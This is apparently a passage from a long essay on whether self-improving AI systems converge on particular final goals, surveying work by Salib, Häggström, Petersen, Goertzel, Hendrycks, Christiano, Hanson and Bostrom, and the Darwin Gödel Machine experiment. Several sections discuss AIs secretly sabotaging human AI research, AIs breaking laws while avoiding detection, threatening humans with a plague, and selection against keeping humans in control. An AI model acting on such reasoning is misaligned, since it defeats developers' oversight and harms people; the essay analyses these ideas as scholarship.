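
### An AI that declines to improve itself

If a self-improving AI can't make sure that its successor will share its goal, it may be better off not building one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such an AI would have the same reason as the people who built it to fear a more capable system with different goals.

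An AI that copies its objective into a successor may still create a competitor. Developers usually reward an AI only for what it does itself, since rewarding it for others' work would teach it very little. An AI trained this way to make paperclips might care only about the paperclips it makes. Its successor, with the same objective, would care only about its own paperclips, and the two would compete for steel.

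Training can also produce goals that differ from the written objective. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to care about bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting instead. It would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure. The first AI couldn't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

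What happens then depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving AI, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (giving it the same goals).

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without pausing |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor |
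| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because easier abilities should appear first. Most people can understand the danger of a misaligned AI, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about the human level, at least if the AIs can influence it. When he wrote in 2024, the leading model, GPT-4, did not seem very good at AI research. AI systems have since taken on some of this work, but mostly on human instructions, so this doesn't show what they would choose to do.

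He also considers whether competition would force AIs to improve themselves against their wishes, as it seems to force companies to build more powerful AI. He thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than companies, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also sabotage human research to prevent anyone from building a more capable system. That would slow self-improvement, but developers whose AI secretly sabotages their work have already partly lost control of it.

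The argument is weaker than it looks for an AI that is willing to gamble. Suppose a successor would be g times as effective and has a chance a of sharing the AI's goal, and that it achieves nothing of value to the AI otherwise. Building it is better than never improving whenever

a × g > 1.

If the successor would be 1,000 times as effective, even a 1 per cent chance of alignment makes the gamble worth ten times as much as staying the same. Waiting until alignment is solved would be better still, but only for an AI that expects to still be running by then. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. His argument therefore works best for an AI that is patient and unlikely to be replaced, or that has little to gain from becoming more capable.

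A complexity maximiser would face the same choice. If it decided to wait, it might stagnate for a long time with its goal intact.

### Shared means and different ends

Even if self-improving AIs could settle on many different final goals, they would still share some instrumental goals. Almost any large goal requires energy and raw materials, and Bostrom argues that even a small one can lead an AI to seek them. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still collect resources from other stars to build defences or to run computers that worked out how best to use the planet. If its probes could copy themselves, it might need only one launch.

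But the AIs would share only an interest in resources. On this view, an AI becomes a complexity maximiser only if its designers choose that goal or its training happens to produce it. Once it has the goal, it has as much reason to keep it as an AI that maximises paperclips has to keep its own.

### Whether reason leads to one goal

This would change if every sufficiently intelligent AI eventually settled on the same goals. In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon gave a reason to expect intelligent machines to abandon foolish goals. They say the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people warn that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes every human mental ability. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal. But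 general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, so an AI that had it could reason about whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an AI that wants to win at Go. Many writers on AI risk expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should stop before it gets to the idea that killing people is bad.

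Häggström replies that the AI could consider this idea and reject it. Greater intelligence makes it easier to avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. For an AI that values only winning at Go, the claim that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false, because "utility" means games won. The AI could understand that killing breaks the Ten Commandments but have no reason to care.

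A self-improving AI could abandon its original goals for moral ones if what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. This requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but thinks it would be unwise to assign the combination zero probability.

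Even this would not guarantee that humans survived. If the moral truth were that pleasure is the only good, the AI might convert all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Complexity maximisation requires a fourth claim, that morality demands as much complexity as possible. If each of the four claims had a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6 per cent.

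Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to argue for an ethical end state without relying on moral truths. He starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips nobody can use because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers can't settle every question like this in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

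But to learn, an agent needs a standard that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the AI corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary, and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the standard can be coherence, which means making beliefs and tentative goals fit together without treating any of them as beyond revision. For example, an AI that learns that a certain material does not exist can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it.

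Coherence also has to extend over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will care and want to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

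Software can copy and divide itself, so there may be no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendant. They are connected by a shared goal that each passes to the next. Petersen extends this connection back to the AI's designers. To be coherent, the AI should interpret its goal as they meant it, so an AI designed to make paperclips would make ones that someone can use. The designers' goals are in turn connected to those of other people. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning may simply be the attempt to make one's own goals coherent with everybody's.

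Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The step back to the designers is probably the weakest in his argument. People now know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, but many use contraception and don't feel incoherent. An agent might also be both coherent and cruel. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently seeks as much suffering as possible.

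He makes an exception for goals simple enough to state in full. A formula for negentropy or Kolmogorov complexity is much closer to such a goal than "maximise paperclips" is. An AI would still have to learn how to apply the formula, for example by deciding which string of bits describes a planet, but it would have less need to work out what its designers meant. So even if the argument holds for AIs with rich, vague goals, it may not apply to one that starts with a short complexity formula.

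### Intelligence that wants more intelligence

Nick Land, a British philosopher associated with accelerationism, expects a different end state, in which intelligence wills its own increase. In his 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality* he argues that values don't come to intelligence from outside. Omohundro's list of shared means already shows that almost any goal gives an agent reason to become more intelligent. Land claims that, in nature, final goals have only ever arisen when a means outgrew the purpose it served. He adds that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that pursues anything else. He regards the superintelligent paperclip maker as a confused idea.

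Human curiosity gives some support to the claim about nature. Learning helped our ancestors find food and avoid predators, and some of their descendants now study prime numbers for pleasure. But evolution produced this change over many generations, and no ancestor decided to turn a means into an end. An agent that could foresee such a change in its own goals would judge it by the goals it already had. An AI built to make paperclips would invest in intelligence only as long as this led to more paperclips.

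Intelligence also uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An AI that had solved the problems relevant to its goal might similarly turn some of its computers into paperclips. Reflection alone would therefore not lead an AI to Land's conclusion. The conclusion depends on competition being so intense that no AI could ever give up computers this way without losing to its rivals.

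Even if he is right, the AI would not end up maximising complexity. Making a mind more intelligent might mean replacing a sprawling program with a shorter and better one. An AI that wanted only to become more intelligent would probably build a huge amount of computing hardware, and the results of its computations might have great logical depth. But it would have no reason to keep a rainforest after learning everything useful from it.

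### Goals that survive a better model of the world

An agent can also lose its goal by learning more about the world. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then discovers that souls don't exist. Goal-content integrity can't help here, because U doesn't refer to anything real, so the AI can't compare E[U | keep U] with anything. Tegmark suspects that goals such as "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way.

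Goals stated in physical terms are less prone to this problem because they would remain well defined as the AI learned more. Tegmark's examples include entropy, causal entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, the AI's ability to predict the future, and the amount of consciousness, if a physical measure of it proves correct. None of these goals is known to protect humans. Tegmark argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI could usually score higher by using their atoms for something else. He also lists the share of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans. An AI maximising the human share would make many human bodies, but the goal would not require their lives to be worth living.

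Goals that mention what people care about may turn out to be undefined, and the ones that are sure to stay defined may leave people out. If all but the physical goals become undefined as a self-improving AI learns more, it might end up maximising something like negentropy.

However, a goal's durability is not a reason to adopt it. An AI that learns there are no souls doesn't start wanting low entropy as a result. It might stop acting, or turn to the closest goal that still makes sense, such as encouraging compassion. Bostrom notes that an agent might translate its goal into its new picture of the world. People did this with heat. They still wanted warm houses after scientists stopped describing heat as a fluid and began explaining it by the motion of molecules.

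It is also unclear whether complexity is a durable goal. The measures closest to what people admire, such as effective complexity, depend on someone's choice of which properties matter, so they may be almost as fragile as goals based on souls or meaning. Crude measures would best survive a new theory of physics, but they give high scores to things that few people value.

### Goals that never settle

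The remaining possibility is that there are no resting points. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) rejects the idea that intelligence starts with a goal. It criticises Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because that definition assumes that an agent, a separate environment and a goal already exist. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that intelligence is already at work when these take shape, and that an agent has to identify a problem before it can solve one.

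A "universal goal" that covered every possible goal would not help, because any action that served one part of it would work against another. Having a goal means taking one perspective among many. Drawing on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Weinbaum and Veitas use "individuation" for the process by which agents and their goals gradually become distinct, and they call this process open-ended intelligence. "Open-ended" here means that no goal or boundary is given in advance, which is a different requirement from producing outputs that are new and learnable.

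The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used this idea against the orthogonality thesis. The thesis covers only what is possible, so *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) compares it to the laws of thermodynamics, which permit someone's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken but give nobody reason to worry that it will. Goertzel argues that people will build and teach AIs rather than pick them at random from all possible minds, and that the AIs will then change through contact with the world. He compares this to a child growing up, who develops new interests as well as getting better at the same things. In his view, an AI's first goals would help it develop, and it would later leave them behind.

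This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the later goals would be good. Goertzel agrees that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. He doubts only that human extinction would be a likely result.

Goertzel's *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* comes closer to complexity maximisation. He proposes that an open-ended intelligence has two main drives, individuation, by which he means continuing to exist as a distinct system, and self-transcendence, or becoming something that its present self could not understand. An observer might be able to identify the system's goals in hindsight, but could not predict its goals after its next transformation. He suggests judging the intelligence of a chain of such systems, each growing out of the one before, by the complexity of their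 environment and of their interactions with it.

That is a measure for an observer, and the systems need not try to increase it. A system could also transform itself into something simpler. If complexity grew, it would be because surviving and changing in a complicated world require it, so complexity would again be a means or a side effect. Goertzel also suggests a wider goal of enabling all systems to survive and transcend themselves. This would give an AI some reason to care about people, but he proposes it as something such an AI should want and doesn't show that self-improvement leads to it.

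If the two drives never change, they are a stable end point after all, and only the lesser goals keep changing. Goertzel accepts that the drives contradict each other, since a system can't both stay itself and become something else. He proposes handling the contradiction with paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false without making every other statement true. He rules out paperclip maximisers as general intelligences because covering the universe in paperclips would destroy the system that did it. He concedes that one might still exist, but he would classify it as a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, which would make it no less dangerous.

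Goal drift may not continue indefinitely. Suppose an AI's goals change at random, but in each round it has a 2 per cent chance of reaching a settled goal and learning to protect it. The chance that it is still drifting is about 13 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.2 per cent after 300. A well-protected goal is an absorbing state, so drift tends to end in one unless the protection fails or the chance of finding it shrinks quickly enough. The calculation does not show which goal the AI would settle on, and maximising complexity is only one possibility.

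Goertzel could reply that AIs that protect their goals would lose to AIs that don't, because an AI that can build any successor it can think of has more designs to choose from than one that insists on passing on its goals. This advantage would be almost nothing if it is easy to put an old goal into a very different machine. But if the obstacles that Salib and Yudkowsky describe are serious, an AI that protects its goals may have to turn down the best designs.

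## Whether competition between AI systems selects for complexity

Competition could determine the long-run goals of AI systems without any agent choosing the result. Suppose thousands of AIs have different goals, and some of these goals help an AI gain resources or lead people to copy it more often. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all AIs will have such goals. This can happen even if every AI preserves its own goal perfectly, because AIs with these goals multiply faster than the others.

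### Variation, retention and differential success

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI and favour selfish systems. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

AIs will probably meet all three conditions for selection. Companies, armies and private users want systems that suit their own needs, so there will be many different AIs. Developers base new versions on old ones, imitate successful rivals and reuse training data, all of which count as retention even if no AI reproduces. Some AIs will attract more users than others because they are useful or appear to be.

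Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be advantageous. Other companies then copy it. Firms that don't keep people in charge of decisions also outcompete firms that do. This could happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations and AIs might go through many in a few minutes.

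The Price equation describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of copies an AI leaves, Δz is the difference in z between the copies and the original, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes during copying.

Suppose half the AIs in a population never break the law and the other half sometimes do. In each round, lawful AIs leave 1 copy each and lawbreaking AIs leave 1.1 on average. If the copies are exact, the lawful share falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent after one round, and to below 1 per cent after 50. If inspectors find and repair 5 per cent of the lawbreaking copies in every round, the lawbreakers level off at 45 per cent of the population. If the inspectors repair more than 9.1 per cent, the lawbreakers die out.

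So a modest advantage is decisive only if nobody corrects it fast enough. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competitive struggle his argument depends on. His three conditions are also too weak to establish his conclusion, since they guarantee only that some traits will spread, not which ones. Breeders, for example, turned wolves into sheepdogs under the same conditions. Selection among AIs will favour selfishness if customers can't detect it or don't mind it, and if the law doesn't punish it.

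### A small difference in growth

Even a slight disadvantage can matter over a long enough time. Suppose two lineages of AI start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and expands at 10 per cent a year, compounding continuously. The other spends a hundredth of its growth on serving humans, so it expands at 9.9 per cent. After t years, the ratio between them is

e^(0.1t) / e^(0.099t) = e^(0.001t).

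The faster lineage is about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 years. By then the lineage that serves humans holds less than 0.005 per cent of the total, even though no one has attacked it.

However, no lineage could grow like this for 10,000 years. At 10 per cent a year, even one that began with a single atom would need all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe within about 1,840 years. By then, the faster lineage would be only about six times as large as the other, and each could grow further only by taking resources from the other. If defending territory is much easier than seizing it, their shares would stay fixed, and local rulers could use their resources however they liked. If attackers have the advantage, the slower lineage could still shrink to almost nothing.

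The example also assumes that the resources the AI uses to serve humans rise in step with its total resources. Suppose the AI starts with 1 unit and uses a fixed 0.001 units a year to serve a human population that doesn't grow. Its growth rate still begins at 9.9 per cent a year, but the fixed amount soon becomes a trivial share of its resources, and after t years it has 0.99e^(0.1t) + 0.01 units. It stays about 1 per cent behind its rival forever. Keeping the present population of the Earth comfortable would take a fixed amount like this, whereas giving humans a constant fraction of everything would take an amount that grows with the AI's resources.

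### Growing first and spending later

An AI that wants a great deal for humans can also put off pursuing those goals, growing as fast as its most ruthless competitor and using its resources for the goals once the race is over. Paul Christiano (2019) develops this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The humans would gain "flexible influence", which they could use later, after working out what they want.

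Suppose such an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI on average, so humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. In practice they could do better, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

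Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that humans may not know how to build AIs that share their goals, so they couldn't copy a strategy of building a very clever AI. Humans are also fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips and doesn't need living people can threaten to release a plague, but humans would gain little by making the same threat against it. People also want to use some of their resources for themselves now. If an AI with 1 per cent of the resources invests all of them and humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of long-run influence could rise to nearly 10 per cent.

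Christiano also suggests that it might be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. People with subtler values couldn't copy that advantage. The goal would then spread because it is easy to explain and defend, even if complex systems were no better at surviving. This is one of the few ways competition could favour complexity as a final goal, but it is speculative, since nobody has shown that people find the idea unusually persuasive.

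In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, and that people can't copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that he meant AIs that follow broad instructions, such as to gather resources and leave the user in control. Such AIs could use strategies their users don't understand, but the users would still have to recognise whether they remain in control.

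Waiting also works only if the competition eventually ends. Otherwise, an AI that stops competing and uses its accumulated resources to pursue its goal falls behind, and one that keeps waiting never achieves any of it. The waiting AI must also keep the same goal throughout, which may be difficult if it has to redesign itself many times to keep up.

### Whether selection favours complexity

Experiments on simple replicators have had mixed results, and in the best-known one selection removed complexity. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put RNA from the virus Qβ into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After a short time they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they did this repeatedly, gradually shortening the time allowed for copying.

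In nature, the RNA has to carry instructions for making part of the enzyme and for infecting bacteria. In the tube it needed neither, and shorter molecules took less time to copy. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and could no longer infect anything. The enzyme completed new copies about 15 times as fast as at the start.

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi changed the conditions in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022). Their RNA had to encode its own copying enzyme, and they kept it in water droplets in oil, which limited how far parasites could spread. Near the end of 240 rounds, the single starting molecule had given rise to five coexisting lineages, three hosts and two parasites. One host helped all the others replicate. So replicators that use the same kind of enzyme can become simpler or form a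 more complex community, depending on which functions they must provide themselves.

In Tierra, a computer world Thomas Ray described in 1991, competition made the community as a whole more intricate but many of its members simpler. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon appeared. They lacked the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that took processor time from the parasites. One program could copy itself independently with 22 instructions, using about a sixth of the processor time the original needed. Ray could reverse the pressure towards shorter programs by giving longer ones more processor time.

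For AI, the equivalent of Ray's setting is how much an extra component helps a system compete, relative to the computation that component requires. Competition to answer simple questions with little computation would tend to make an AI smaller, while competition against inventive rivals might require a large and varied set of skills.

Later researchers measured complexity more carefully. Adami, Ofria and Collier, in *Evolution of biological complexity* (2000), used a similar computer world called Avida and counted how much information a population's programs contained about their surroundings:

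C = L − H,

where L is the length of the program and H is the total entropy of its positions across the population, in units that make a completely random position count as 1. A position where any instruction works equally well therefore adds nothing to C, while one where every surviving program has the same instruction adds 1. In an unchanging environment, C tended to rise, because selection removed programs that had lost useful information. But a fixed environment offers only so much to learn.

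In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami rewarded Avida programs for carrying out logical operations. The hardest operation was comparing two strings of bits and reporting where they matched. Selection produced it in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only operation rewarded.

None of these experiments shows whether complexity can keep growing. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a test that tracks how long new components persist and how widely they spread, and compares the results with those from a copy of the system in which survival is random. The fossil record passed the test, but the early computer worlds that Bedau and colleagues checked in 1998 failed. Alastair Channon's system Geb, in which creatures with simulated nervous systems fight and reproduce, later passed the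 test.

Channon returned to Geb in *Maximum individual complexity is indefinitely scalable in Geb* (2019), with runs that took years of computing time. The complexity of the most complex creature levelled off if he enlarged only the world or only the maximum size of the nervous system. When he enlarged both, it kept rising, but only as the logarithm of their size. Going from a thousand creatures to a million would therefore add as much complexity as going from a million to a billion. If competition between AIs worked the same way, complexity could grow without limit while consuming nearly all the available resources for very small gains.

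More recent experiments started with less hand-built material. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *Computational Life* (2024), filled a virtual soup with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could edit itself, and separated them again. They rewarded no behaviour, but self-copying programs took over in about 40 per cent of runs within 16,000 rounds. They detected these takeovers by a jump in "high-order entropy", which measures how much further the soup can be compressed than the frequencies of individual bytes would allow. A soup full of identical copies scores well on this measure, so the jump shows that organisation appeared, but not that it would keep growing.

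*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to competition between AI-designed systems. A language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another in shared memory, and each new program had to beat the earlier ones. As this arms race went on, the programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced, and separate runs produced programs that behaved more alike.

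The history of life on Earth is often the main reason for expecting complexity to grow, but some of that growth may have happened without selection favouring complexity. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that life began close to the lowest possible complexity, so it could spread only upwards. Suppose a lineage starts at zero complexity and gains or loses one unit with equal chance at each step, but can't go below zero. After 10,000 steps its average complexity is about 80, even though selection favoured neither direction. Simple life has also remained common, with bacteria still far outnumbering animals. AIs that began as large and complicated systems would have plenty of room to become simpler, so the same process needn't make them more complex.

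### Lean competitors

Competition could also produce a very complex world that contains little of what people value. Bostrom considers this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggests that love, humour, art and play may have spread because they helped our ancestors survive or show their fitness to potential partners. For minds that run on computers, these activities might be a waste of processor time.

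In one of Bostrom's scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised modules that communicate in a standard format. The modules are more efficient than a general-purpose mind, so eventually they do everything. Bostrom allows that a network of such modules might not be conscious. Its factories, trade and technology could be far more intricate than ours, and it would score highly on many measures of complexity. In another scenario, minds work all the time and never enjoy themselves, because any that took time off would be replaced by copies that didn't.

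AIs that could inspect each other's code or test each other directly could prove their quality using fewer resources than writing poetry would take. This weakens the optimistic argument that such displays would survive because agents always need to prove their quality to one another.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how selection might operate in space. In his model, colonists land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and then send out "seeds" to settle new ones. Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next. Whatever the original colonists wanted, the leading edge eventually consists of those who maximise

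x/T, provided that each seed produces at least one successful descendant.

Anyone who stays longer to build a museum falls behind the front. At the front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, however many the oasis sends, so tougher seeds are extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the survival rate to one in a million.

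Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use resources that support rapid growth and skip those that would take too long to exploit. Those who fall behind have inherited the same preferences, so they try to catch up rather than build a lasting civilisation. A region that the colonisation front has crossed might contain old launchers, rubbish and large amounts of unused matter, which by most standards is not maximum complexity.

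The model assumes that colonists' values vary or change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, that nobody can enforce ownership of an unoccupied oasis, and that the process runs long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, questions the last assumption. It contrasts Hanson's short hops with colonisation over very long distances, which involves few generations and so gives selection less time to act. Hanson leaves open what slower waves of colonists with different preferences would do after the first wave had passed.

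The speed of light also limits what a civilisation can gain by being ruthless. Suppose one civilisation launches probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and a more reckless neighbour uses extra resources to reach 99.1 per cent. Over a billion light years, the slower probes arrive about a million years later, which adds only 0.1 per cent to the journey time. If both started at the same time, the careful civilisation would still reach most of the stars on its own side first. It could then use them for something other than further expansion, if it could defend them.

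### A singleton as a way to stop selection

The outcome might therefore depend on whether competitors can make and enforce agreements. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the mix of ruthless and restrained descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom goes further, arguing that only a singleton could reliably control evolution over the long run. It could tax the fastest-growing agents or forbid them to copy themselves without limit, and it could do so without running everything. In the two-lineage example above, where serving humans slows a lineage's growth by 0.1 percentage points, the singleton would only have to slow the lineage that refused by slightly more than that.

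*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in Palladium, a magazine of political and social ideas, argues that no singleton could hold together. A successful agent changes the world so much that its values no longer have a clear meaning, as has happened to the American idea of liberty since the 18th century. A large agent also needs specialised parts, which compete for resources, so its data centres on opposite coasts might end up in armed conflict. A singleton has no outside enemy, which is what leads nations to put such conflicts aside. The essay adds that researchers at MIRI spent years looking for a design that would provably stay unified, and failed because of results such as Löb's theorem.

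The theorems are weaker evidence than Palladium suggests, because they limit what a system can prove about itself, not how reliable it can be. For example, a singleton could keep three copies of its goal and, after every rewrite, restore any copy that differed from the other two. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed change per rewrite, the chance of two changing in the same rewrite is about 3 in a million. The goal would then have a more than 98 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 rewrites, compared with less than 1 per cent for a single copy. But this would not help with a concept that had gone out of date, because all three copies would contain it.

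A singleton with factions faces a problem similar to the body's, where each cell could do better for a time by multiplying freely. Most cells don't, because the body's controls repair or kill the ones that start. These controls are imperfect, and about four in ten Americans develop cancer during their lives. Elephants have far more cells than humans but seem to die of cancer less often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. A large system therefore need not break down from within if its controls improve as it grows. But all bodies eventually die, and a singleton would have to suppress its factions for billions of years.

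Palladium's argument about values is also a weaker objection than its argument about power. A singleton whose goals drifted could still prevent challengers from growing, just as a state can change its constitution and keep its army. It would fail to preserve what its founders cared about, but it would still keep selection between independent AIs under control. If it did break up, the "law of the jungle" would return, according to the essay. That would favour agents good at surviving, and they would be complex only as far as complexity helped them survive.

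### Paperclips against living things

A more hopeful argument is that competition would favour AIs that fill space with diverse, adaptive life over those with pointless goals, such as making paperclips. Paperclips can't repair themselves, notice an attack or invent a defence, so an AI that turned its territory into them would be an easy target. On this view, any competent AI would have to invest in flexible intelligence to deal with threats it couldn't foresee. Because signals take years to travel between stars, it would also need capable minds in each place, and these would adapt to different local conditions.

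This gives a fair reason to expect intelligence to spread, but what an AI builds while it is under threat need not be what it wants. A patient paperclip maker could copy its rival's strategy, spread the same adaptive minds and make the clips once its territory was secure. Strategy-stealing works as well for it as for an AI that wants to help humans. Variety is not always the best defence either, since identical machines are easier to design and can share spare parts. Minds that exist to guard territory might also be miserable, or not conscious at all.

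An AI that values diverse life for its own sake has an advantage only if that life also helps it compete. A forest that contributes nothing to defence takes up matter and energy, as a heap of paperclips does. The same is true of whatever a complexity maximiser would build. A maximiser of Kolmogorov complexity, for example, would have to fill storage with random data it could never use, while a rival without this goal could use the same storage to plan.

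## What self-improving and self-directed AI systems have done so far

Researchers have built AI systems that edit their own code, and have left others running without a task. These experiments give some evidence about how self-improvement works in practice and what current models do when nobody gives them a goal. They last hours or weeks, so they can't show an end state.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

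Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change is beneficial before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model is frozen, so the system edits only the code.

The process starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each iteration has five steps:

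1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

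A simplified version of the selection rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring to get its weight. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 10, while one that solves 20 per cent and has no offspring has a weight of 20, so the system is twice as likely to pick the second agent.

Over 80 iterations in about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task and choose the best, and to take their earlier attempts into account.

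Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive let the full system recover from such mistakes. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one that made the edits, the original code scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent.

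The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for unsolvable tasks, but the benchmark has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These defects make a score of 50 per cent hard to interpret, but they probably explain little of the rise from 20 per cent, since the first and last agents used the same model.

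Selection may have inflated the gains too. The score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from luck or from a good fit to those particular tasks.

According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), if the model is frozen, one fixed program with access to the same model and other resources could simulate the entire self-editing process. Self-editing therefore doesn't make any new kind of task computable, though it can greatly reduce the resources a task needs or make success more likely.

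The later agents had more tools and more elaborate procedures than the first one, but this is poor evidence of a general tendency towards complexity. The designers had each parent propose a feature to add, and the score did not penalise longer code. In Tierra, where processor time was scarce, many programs became shorter.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit. Its designers wrote this procedure by hand for coding. It works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. That might not be true of other skills, such as writing poetry.

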